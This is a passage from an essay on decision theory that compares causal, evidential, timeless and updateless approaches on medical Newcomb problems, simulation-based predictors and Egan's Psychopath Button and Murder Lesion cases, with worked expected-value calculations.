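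Suppose Louie's credence that he has CGTA is 0.5. Using the death rates from the second study, his risk of dying is 48.5% if he chews (0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8%) and 55% if he abstains (0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11%). Under the timeless theory, he should chew. According to Yudkowsky, someone who abstains to lower their chance of having the gene is imagining that their own decision changes while everyone else who reasons identically still chews. He finds the same inconsistency in CDT's recommendation for Andy.

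The story is a weaker objection to EDT than it looks. If Louie can tell which procedure he is using, he already knows whether he has CGTA, and EDT also recommends chewing gum. But the timeless calculation recommends gum even if he can't tell, so it doesn't depend on self-knowledge as the tickle defence does.

A predictor that reads a gene seems to call for the same treatment. Your procedure's conclusion has no effect on anyone's DNA, so the timeless theory's calculation matches CDT's and favours two-boxing. A reply to *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* supposes that every program contains a constant called TMP3, and that programs in which it is "true" tend to one-box. A predictor that looks only at TMP3 fills the box or leaves it empty regardless of what the rest of the program concludes, so the program might as well take both boxes. This argument doesn't apply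 to a predictor that reads the whole program and works out its choice. The reader who proposed the example added that they might still one-box, because they weren't sure enough of the reasoning.

Yudkowsky suggests trying the other act once as a practical check. An evidentialist without CGTA who chewed gum for a few months would find that abscesses stayed rare, contrary to the prediction that had led her to abstain. Similarly, a carrier who tried one-boxing would still find the opaque box empty. But a habitual two-boxer who tried one-boxing against a predictor that simulates people would find the million.

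Yudkowsky also gives the causalist's answer, which is that the simulation predicted the experiment. On this view, a proper test would have some force unknown to the predictor press the button for one box, and the opaque box would then be empty. This answer is consistent, and CDT does distinguish between the two predictors before they act, since a commitment to one-box could influence a scan of your mind but not a DNA test. Unlike CDT, Yudkowsky's theory lets that distinction affect the choice after the predictor has finished.

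### How did the predictor pick its gene?

In reply to Oesterheld, Dai argued that an updateless agent can't decide until it knows how the predictor came to test for this gene. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have a gene, U, that makes them reason updatelessly. Another 300 have a gene, C, that makes them always take both boxes. The remaining 100 have neither gene and always take one box. The predictor tests everyone for a single gene and gives the million to those who lack it. The 600 updateless people all use the same procedure, so they all make the same choice.

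If the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to test for U or C, the updateless people's choice has no effect on who gets a million, and they gain $1,000 each by two-boxing. Their choice does matter if the predictor studies the population and tests for whichever gene is most common among two-boxers. If the updateless people two-box, 600 of the 900 two-boxers have U, so the predictor tests for U and leaves their opaque boxes empty. If they one-box, every two-boxer has C, so the predictor tests for C and the updateless people each get a million.

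| How the predictor picks the gene | Updateless people's average if they one-box | Their average if they two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between U and C | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Commonest gene among two-boxers | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

That is why Dai thought it mattered that nobody had searched for a gene linked to chewing gum.

Oesterheld replied that his story describes the tested gene as the two-boxing gene. If updateless people one-box, they probably lack it, and if they two-box, they probably have it, so one-boxing looks better however the predictor chose. The example partly supports this. Suppose the coin picked the gene, and you then learn that it goes with two-boxing. If the updateless people one-box, the gene must be C, and they are certain to get the million. If they two-box, it could be either gene, and they have an even chance of getting the million. One-boxing therefore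 seems to be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

Dai answered that the same number of boxes contain the million under both policies, and the same people get them. When the coin picks U, the updateless people still get nothing by one-boxing, but the tested gene now goes with one-boxing, so the case no longer fits Oesterheld's description. An updateless agent counts those losses because it evaluates the policy as if it had not yet learned anything about the gene. Someone who thinks you should use everything you have learned will leave them out and side with Oesterheld. Dai and Oesterheld therefore disagree partly about updating on evidence, and would still disagree about that even if they agreed about how the predictor works.

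Oesterheld also doubted that a predictor which mostly tests unrelated genes poses a Newcomb problem, since the two-boxing gene would then have little to do with who gets the money. He didn't see how CGTA differed from his own case, because the body always reads the CGTA gene and eventually produces abscesses, just as his predictor always reads the two-boxing gene and leaves the box empty. He is right that both effects are reliable, but Dai's argument concerns how the gene acquired its role.

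The updateless people's best choice also depends on how common they are. If only 200 of the 1,000 had U, C would be the most common gene among two-boxers whatever the updateless people did, so they should take both boxes. Few people have heard of updateless decision theory, so a gene that only its followers have is unlikely to be the one a predictor finds. In the original example, though, a slight suspicion that the predictor searched for the most common gene instead of tossing a coin is enough to favour one-boxing. If the probability that it searched is w, one-boxing gains the updateless people w × $1,000,000 − $1,000 on average, which is positive when w exceeds 0.1%.

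### When a study stands in for a simulation

Another reader gave a more general reason to one-box against a gene test. A study of how people with different genes choose can serve as a simulation of you if its subjects had similar information to yours and decided in a similar way. If nearly all of them acted on impulse or knew nothing about the gene, their choices didn't come from your decision procedure, so you can take both boxes.

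Oesterheld accepted the condition, but he wanted the subjects to differ from you enough that it would sound strange to call them simulations of you. He had considered treating the study as a simulation but decided against it, because the studies in the medical cases would then be partial simulations too. He wondered whether timeless decision theory would in that case amount to EDT. A reader answered that the two theories are very similar when the evidence concerns what your own procedure will conclude, but differ when your act is a sign of something else, such as a gene that gives you a craving.

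Much therefore depends on what counts as the same procedure, an idea that Oesterheld called a bit vague. Two calculators multiplying the same numbers clearly run the same procedure. Yudkowsky also counts two people as running the same computation if each works out in the same way what would be best for themselves. It is much less clear whether a philosopher who two-boxes because of the dominance argument runs the same procedure as a study subject who two-boxes on a hunch that happens to resemble it. If a study contains only people of the second kind, the philosopher can't get a definite answer from the timeless theory until someone says how much resemblance is enough.

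### Adding a simulation to the coin flip

Treutlein saw that the gene in Oesterheld's story might be an indirect simulation. Partly for that reason, he replaced it with a coin that Omega tossed before creating you, since a coin toss isn't a decision procedure. In *Did EDT get it right all along?* he then described a variant in which Omega still tosses the coin and makes you a one-boxer or a two-boxer accordingly, but fills the opaque box based on a simulation of your decision.

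Every probability and payoff stays the same. Treutlein expected an updateless agent to one-box in this version but was inclined to think it would two-box without the simulation. He found it confusing that the best choice could change even though the link between choice and payoff had not changed.

Readers who favour these theories disagreed about the version without the simulation. One held that functional decision theory recommends two-boxing there and that this is not a mistake, because Omega would have made a tails person two-box whatever theory it gave them. Another, who had worked on updateless decision theory for years, thought that a selfish updateless agent would one-box. The agent can prove from the problem's description that one-boxing implies finding the million, and on this reader's version of the theory that proof is enough. If so, the simulation makes no difference to the updateless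 agent either.

One way to test whether this should matter is to let Omega make errors. Suppose 1% of the people it creates choose the opposite of what the coin dictated, and the simulation detects this. For 1,000 people, with the coin landing heads for half of them, the results are as follows.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, no simulation | 495 people, $1,000,000 each | 5 people, $1,001,000 each |
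| Tails, no simulation | 5 people, $0 each | 495 people, $1,000 each |
| Heads, with simulation | 495 people, $1,000,000 each | 5 people, $1,000 each |
| Tails, with simulation | 5 people, $1,000,000 each | 495 people, $1,000 each |

Among people with the same coin result, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers without the simulation and $999,000 poorer with it. Without errors, the groups of five disappear and the two records become identical. The simulation can therefore matter even when the probabilities are unchanged, because its effect can't be seen in a record without exceptions.

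EDT's advice to one-box without the simulation doesn't depend on any histories being impossible, though Treutlein could repeat his complaint about relying on histories that can't happen. EDT still recommends one-boxing when Omega sometimes errs, because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. A causalist takes both boxes in every version, because the simulation has ended by the time they choose.

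### Might you be the simulation?

Neal argues that a causalist should one-box if the predictor works by simulating them. A predictor can be moderately accurate by sorting people into categories, but he thinks it could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating each person's thoughts in detail. A choice might depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation, and no category captures such things. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation would then be conscious, and while deliberating you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation or the original person.

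If you are the original, one-boxing costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. Two-boxing is therefore no longer dominant. With a credence of 0.5 in each possibility, CDT favours one-boxing by

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This calculation doesn't include the predictor's accuracy, R. CDT recommends one-boxing if your credence that you are the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001, which is far below a half. EDT favours one-boxing by R × $999,000, because it also counts your choice as evidence of what the other version of you does.

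The argument requires the simulation to care about the original, since the simulation will probably cease to exist soon after choosing and will never spend the money. Neal thinks indifference would be bizarre in someone who has almost the same thoughts as the original and can't rule out being that person. If you would be indifferent, you can gain only if you are the original, so CDT recommends two-boxing again. CDT also recommends two-boxing if simulations have no experiences, because you would then know that you weren't one. Neal would treat such a simulation like prediction by category.

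Neal doubts that anyone could build a perfect simulator. Quantum mechanics rules out copying a person's exact physical state, and he expects that even a good simulation would sometimes choose differently from the original. A predictor might therefore run three simulations and follow the majority. Neal calculates that your best plan would then be to two-box at random about once in 6,000 times. This gains only eight cents on average over always one-boxing, but he takes it to refute the idea that you and your simulations are a single person who must always choose alike. The result is less of a problem for functional decision theory, which could recommend the same plan because a shared procedure can have each copy randomise separately.

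None of this gives you a reason to one-box when the predictor uses a DNA test, because no deliberation takes place in your DNA. Yudkowsky's timeless theory and Neal's version of CDT disagree about a predictor that finds a short cut, as Gauss did, and reaches your conclusion without creating a second mind. Yudkowsky's theory recommends one-boxing because the prediction still depends on what you conclude. On Neal's account, you would know that you weren't the simulation, so CDT would recommend two-boxing. Neal can say that no short cut would be right 99.99% of the time. A short cut that is right 90% of the time is harder to dismiss, and Yudkowsky could imagine a perceptive person achieving that accuracy after an hour's conversation.

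## What if the choice reveals a property that makes it harmful?

Because two-boxing is dominant, what your choice reveals about your status can't change CDT's answer. It could if the gene affected the value of taking the transparent box. Suppose the predictor later collects a $3,000 fine from every carrier who took the transparent box. Two-boxing then leaves non-carriers $1,000 better off than one-boxing would, but leaves carriers $2,000 worse off, so it is no longer dominant. If q is your credence that you are a carrier, two-boxing is better under CDT by $1,000 − q × $3,000, so CDT favors it only when q is below one third. But your choice is evidence about q. If you are sure you will two-box, q is 0.9 and one-boxing looks better by $1,700, whereas if you are sure you will one-box, q is 0.1 and two-boxing looks better by $700. EDT still recommends one-boxing, as it did without the fine.

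### The Psychopath Button

Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005) uses cases of this kind to argue that CDT is false. In the best-known one, which appeared in print in 2007, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he cares much more about staying alive. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

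Let pressing be worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and let not pressing be worth 0. Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 5% at first, but would be 90% if he pressed and zero if he didn't. Those credences fit a population of 1,800 people:

| | Psychopaths | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Don't press | 0 | 1,710 − 10 = 1,700 | 1,700 |
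| Total | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |

The two theories value pressing as follows:

U(press) = 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5

V(press) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

Since not pressing is worth 0, Paul apparently should press the button under CDT, but he should not under EDT. Egan thinks pressing is clearly irrational.

Unlike the smoking lesion, psychopathy kills a person here only if they press the button. The lesion causes cancer whether or not someone smokes, so refusing a cigarette gains them nothing. Refraining from pressing the button would save Paul's life if he were a psychopath, as well as being good news. This makes the case awkward for causalists, who are supposed to care about what their acts bring about. Egan agrees with them about smoking and thinks the mistake EDT makes there is fatal to it.

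In Egan's other main case, the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She is a good shot, but she knows that a brain lesion makes people both attempt murder and miss. Egan values hitting at 10, missing at −10 and not shooting at 0. Suppose Mary's credence that she would hit if she shot is 0.7, but would fall to 0.2 if she learned that she was going to shoot. The value of shooting is then 4 under CDT and −6 under EDT. Joyce (2012) discusses a version in which Alfred is a despot and shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it. In that version, CDT recommends shooting only if your credence that you have the lesion is below 25%.

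Egan argues that CDT's use of unconditional credences conflicts with its motto, which is to do whatever you expect to have the best results. He illustrates the conflict with an infallible oracle who predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. You should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than poison your neighbours' dogs in the hope of escaping the bite. Egan thinks CDT can recommend poisoning the dogs because it doesn't take into account your knowledge that this will fail.

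He admits that some people don't find it obviously irrational to shoot in Murder Lesion, but says nearly everyone finds it irrational to press the button. *Egan and Agents*, which defends a modified form of EDT, reports similar results from informal polls of philosophers who hadn't studied decision theory. These results are weak evidence, and people might also reject pressing the button for moral reasons, since it involves mass killing. The version with the fine has the same structure without the killing, but the polls didn't ask about anything like it.

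### Decisions that look wrong once made

An act passes Jeffrey's test if it still looks best once you have decided on it. If Paul decides to press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9 and the value of pressing under CDT becomes −89, so pressing fails the test. If he decides not to press, his credence falls to zero and the value of pressing becomes 10, so not pressing fails too.

CDT's value for pressing depends on how likely Paul thinks he is to press:

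| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 5.6% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 10.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −39.5 |
| 100% | 90% | −89 |

When Paul is certain that he will press, CDT and EDT give pressing the same value. Their values differ at the start only because Paul is then about 94% sure that he won't.

Arntzenius is less sure than Egan that pressing is irrational, and can see why a causalist would say that Paul should ignore the evidence and press. He objects that Paul can foresee regretting whatever he decides. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where deciding to two-box passes Jeffrey's test.

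Gibbard and Harper had already discussed unstable decisions in Death in Damascus. According to Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, they considered the instability an oddity of such cases and not a fault in CDT. That may be right, but it doesn't help someone deciding what to do about the button.

### Deliberating until the options tie

Joyce and Arntzenius both deny that Paul should act on the value of 4.5. As Plommer explains, Joyce thinks that Paul's initial credences conflict with his belief that he follows CDT, because CDT favours pressing, yet Paul thinks there is only a 1 in 18 chance that he will press. Paul can correct this without giving anything up by noticing which way he is leaning, and Joyce holds that CDT itself requires him to use such information before he acts.

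Paul therefore becomes more confident that he will press. This raises his credence that he is a psychopath, which in turn makes pressing less attractive. If x is his credence that he is a psychopath, the two options are equally good when

10 × (1 − x) − 100 × x = 0

so x is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Paul is then about 10.1% confident that he will press. If he became more confident than that, pressing would look worse than refraining and he would lean back. If he became less confident, it would look better. He has no reason to move away from this point while he is still deliberating.

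Joyce says that Paul may then either press the button or not. On this account, CDT never simply recommends pressing it, so Egan's counterexample applies to a recommendation that CDT makes only to people who are still deliberating.

Arntzenius reaches the same credences through Skyrms's model of deliberation, but interprets them differently. He tentatively treats Paul's final credences about what he will do as the decision itself. Decision theory then determines how confident Paul should be that he will press, but not whether pressing is rational, a result Arntzenius calls "odd, to say the least". One advantage of this view is that it always gives an answer if there are finitely many acts and states, and if small changes in credences lead only to small changes in how the agent revises them. Under those conditions, there must be at least one set of credences that the agent has no reason to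 revise.

### Is a tie the right answer?

People who think Paul should leave the button alone will not be satisfied to hear that pressing is just as good. Among 990 people with his final credences, 90 would be psychopaths. If somebody made all 990 press, the psychopaths would lose 9,000 in total and the other 900 would gain 9,000, for an average of zero. The average would also be zero if nobody pressed, which is why CDT finds a tie. But if 100 people press, including all 90 psychopaths, those 100 will lose an average of 89.

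A causalist can say that the −89 reflects who presses, not what pressing does, just as two-boxers win little because so many of them carry the gene. This answer is consistent but has less support here than in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers do better than one-boxers among both carriers and non-carriers. Pressing is better only for people who aren't psychopaths.

Plommer shows that Arntzenius's proposal doesn't remove the regret either. Suppose Paul settles on pressing with a probability of 10.1%. Because nine in ten people who press are psychopaths, this plan is worth 0.101 × (−89), or about −9. Once he adopts it, pressing for certain and refraining for certain are each worth 0 under CDT, so he would prefer either one to the plan. Arntzenius gets zero for the plan by averaging the values of the two acts, which would be correct only if being a psychopath were unrelated to which act the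 plan led to.

Plommer compares this mistake to a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. A bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet that Tim is whichever animal Tom is not, you are sure to lose.

Paul might let a die decide, since its result could hardly depend on his mental health. Plommer replies that the act would then no longer be evidence about whether he is a psychopath, which contradicts the story. If the act is still evidence, no decision in this case passes Jeffrey's test, whether to press, refrain or leave it to chance. Plommer concludes that rationality can't require decisions to pass the test, because it can't require the impossible. He tentatively accepts Joyce's account of what Paul should believe, and agrees that either act is then permissible.

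Paul's options are tied, but he still has to choose one, and as soon as he begins to choose pressing, he has evidence that he shouldn't. Joyce later suggested that he simply "pick", meaning select one of several equally good options without further regard to their value. Gallow questions this with a case adapted from Ahmed. An evil genius has put poison in one of two vials, and she is 60% likely to have put it in the vial you will drink. For a tiny fee, you can let a coin toss decide, which she can't predict.

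According to Joyce, you should deliberate until you are equally likely to choose either vial. Each then seems to have a 50% chance of containing the poison, so under CDT you shouldn't pay for the coin. But picking a vial yourself will kill you 60% of the time. If you were deciding now whether your future self should pick or toss the coin, then under CDT you should pay for the coin. Gallow can't see why the danger of picking should matter under CDT when you decide beforehand whether to pick, but not when you make that decision and pick a vial in the same deliberation.

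Jack Spencer and Ian Wells similarly argue that CDT recommends taking risks in some unstable problems where playing safe would be rational. Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that CDT recommends the risky option only to people who are neutral about risk. At the tie, a risk-averse Paul would prefer a guaranteed 0 to a 1 in 11 chance of death.

This helps explain why refraining seems so sensible, but it doesn't make the decision stable. If Paul gave the prospect of death double weight, the options would tie when his credence that he is a psychopath was 1/21 instead of 1/11. If he became certain that he would refrain, he would also become certain that he wasn't a psychopath, and pressing would then seem to gain him 10 without risk, however cautious he was.

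### Does Egan change the description?

Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan rejects CDT's verdict by using a description of the decision that is inconsistent with the one CDT evaluates. In the button case, for example, CDT's value of 4.5 is for someone who is 95% sure that he isn't a psychopath and so doesn't expect to press. Egan calls pressing irrational because a person who presses should expect to die. Nobody can have both sets of beliefs at once, and CDT agrees that pressing is a terrible idea for someone with the second set.

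This is a good defence of CDT's arithmetic, but Egan could reply that Paul needs advice he can still accept as he acts on it. Cantwell grants that CDT can recommend acts that no longer look best once the agent decides on them, which makes it hard to form a stable intention. He proposes treating decision theory as a theory of rational decision making, not of rational acts, because deciding can change what you believe before you act. The objection to the tie also remains, since the people in that argument have consistent beliefs throughout.

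Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the existing objections to CDT, so they can't refute it if the familiar Newcomb cases don't. The objections clearly overlap to some extent, since the complaint that people who press average −89 is much like "Why ain'cha rich?", and someone who rejects that complaint in Newcomb's problem can't simply accept it here. But Egan's cases also raise a difficulty that Newcomb's problem doesn't, because a causalist who takes both boxes never has to change their mind.

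### What this means for the boxes

A causalist could accept everything Egan says about the button and still take both boxes. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, separates the aim of a decision theory from its method. The aim is to choose the act that is better given how outcomes actually depend on what you do. You usually don't know how they depend on it, so you have to estimate how much better one act is than the other. Pruss thinks medical Newcomb cases show that EDT's method of estimating can fail, and Egan's cases show the same about CDT's, but neither kind of case undermines the aim. With the two-boxing gene, you don't need an estimate, because two-boxing is better by the same amount whether or not you carry the gene.

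In the version with the fine, CDT's advice is unstable only if the fine is between about $1,111 and $10,000. Two-boxing is dominant if the fine is less than $1,000. Between $1,000 and about $1,111, two-boxing is no longer dominant, but it looks better even to someone who has decided on it and is 90% sure of being a carrier. Above $10,000, one-boxing looks better even to someone who is 90% sure of not being a carrier, so CDT recommends it as firmly as EDT does.

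Egan's cases are a stronger objection to a general argument for two-boxing, that you should always ignore what your act indicates about things you can't change. A causalist who refuses to press the button because pressing it would show that he is a psychopath has given up that rule. He must then explain why the evidence matters for the button but not for the boxes. He can answer that evidence about a hidden property matters only if it could change which act is better, and no evidence about the gene could do that. This answer relies on the dominance argument, which evidentialists already reject, so it gives them no new reason to take both boxes.

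*Egan and Agents* tries to reach both verdicts within EDT. It proposes that you follow EDT unless you can know in advance that the evidence from your act would mislead you. If you can, you should calculate as if the hidden property were equally likely whichever act you chose. In the case of the two-boxing gene, this makes two-boxing better by $1,000. In the button case, the proposal keeps EDT's advice not to press. Price would deny that EDT needs this correction in medical cases, because he thinks EDT already gives the right advice there.

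MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, suggests that people may respond differently to smoking and the button because they aren't sure which decision theory is right. One simple way to allow for this is to weight each theory's values by your credence in it. Suppose you are 90% confident in CDT and 10% in EDT. With the textbook's values, smoking is better by 1 under CDT and worse by 5 under EDT, so its weighted value is better by 0.4. Pressing the button is better by 4.5 under CDT and worse by 89 under EDT, so its weighted value is worse by 4.85. By this method, someone with these credences should smoke but not press the button.

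MacAskill thinks taking this uncertainty into account provides new arguments for CDT over EDT. But in the running example, the same simple weighting favours one-boxing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 under CDT and worse by $799,000 under EDT, so for someone who is 90% confident in CDT, one-boxing comes out ahead by $79,000. The weighting favours two-boxing only if they are more than 99.87% confident in CDT.
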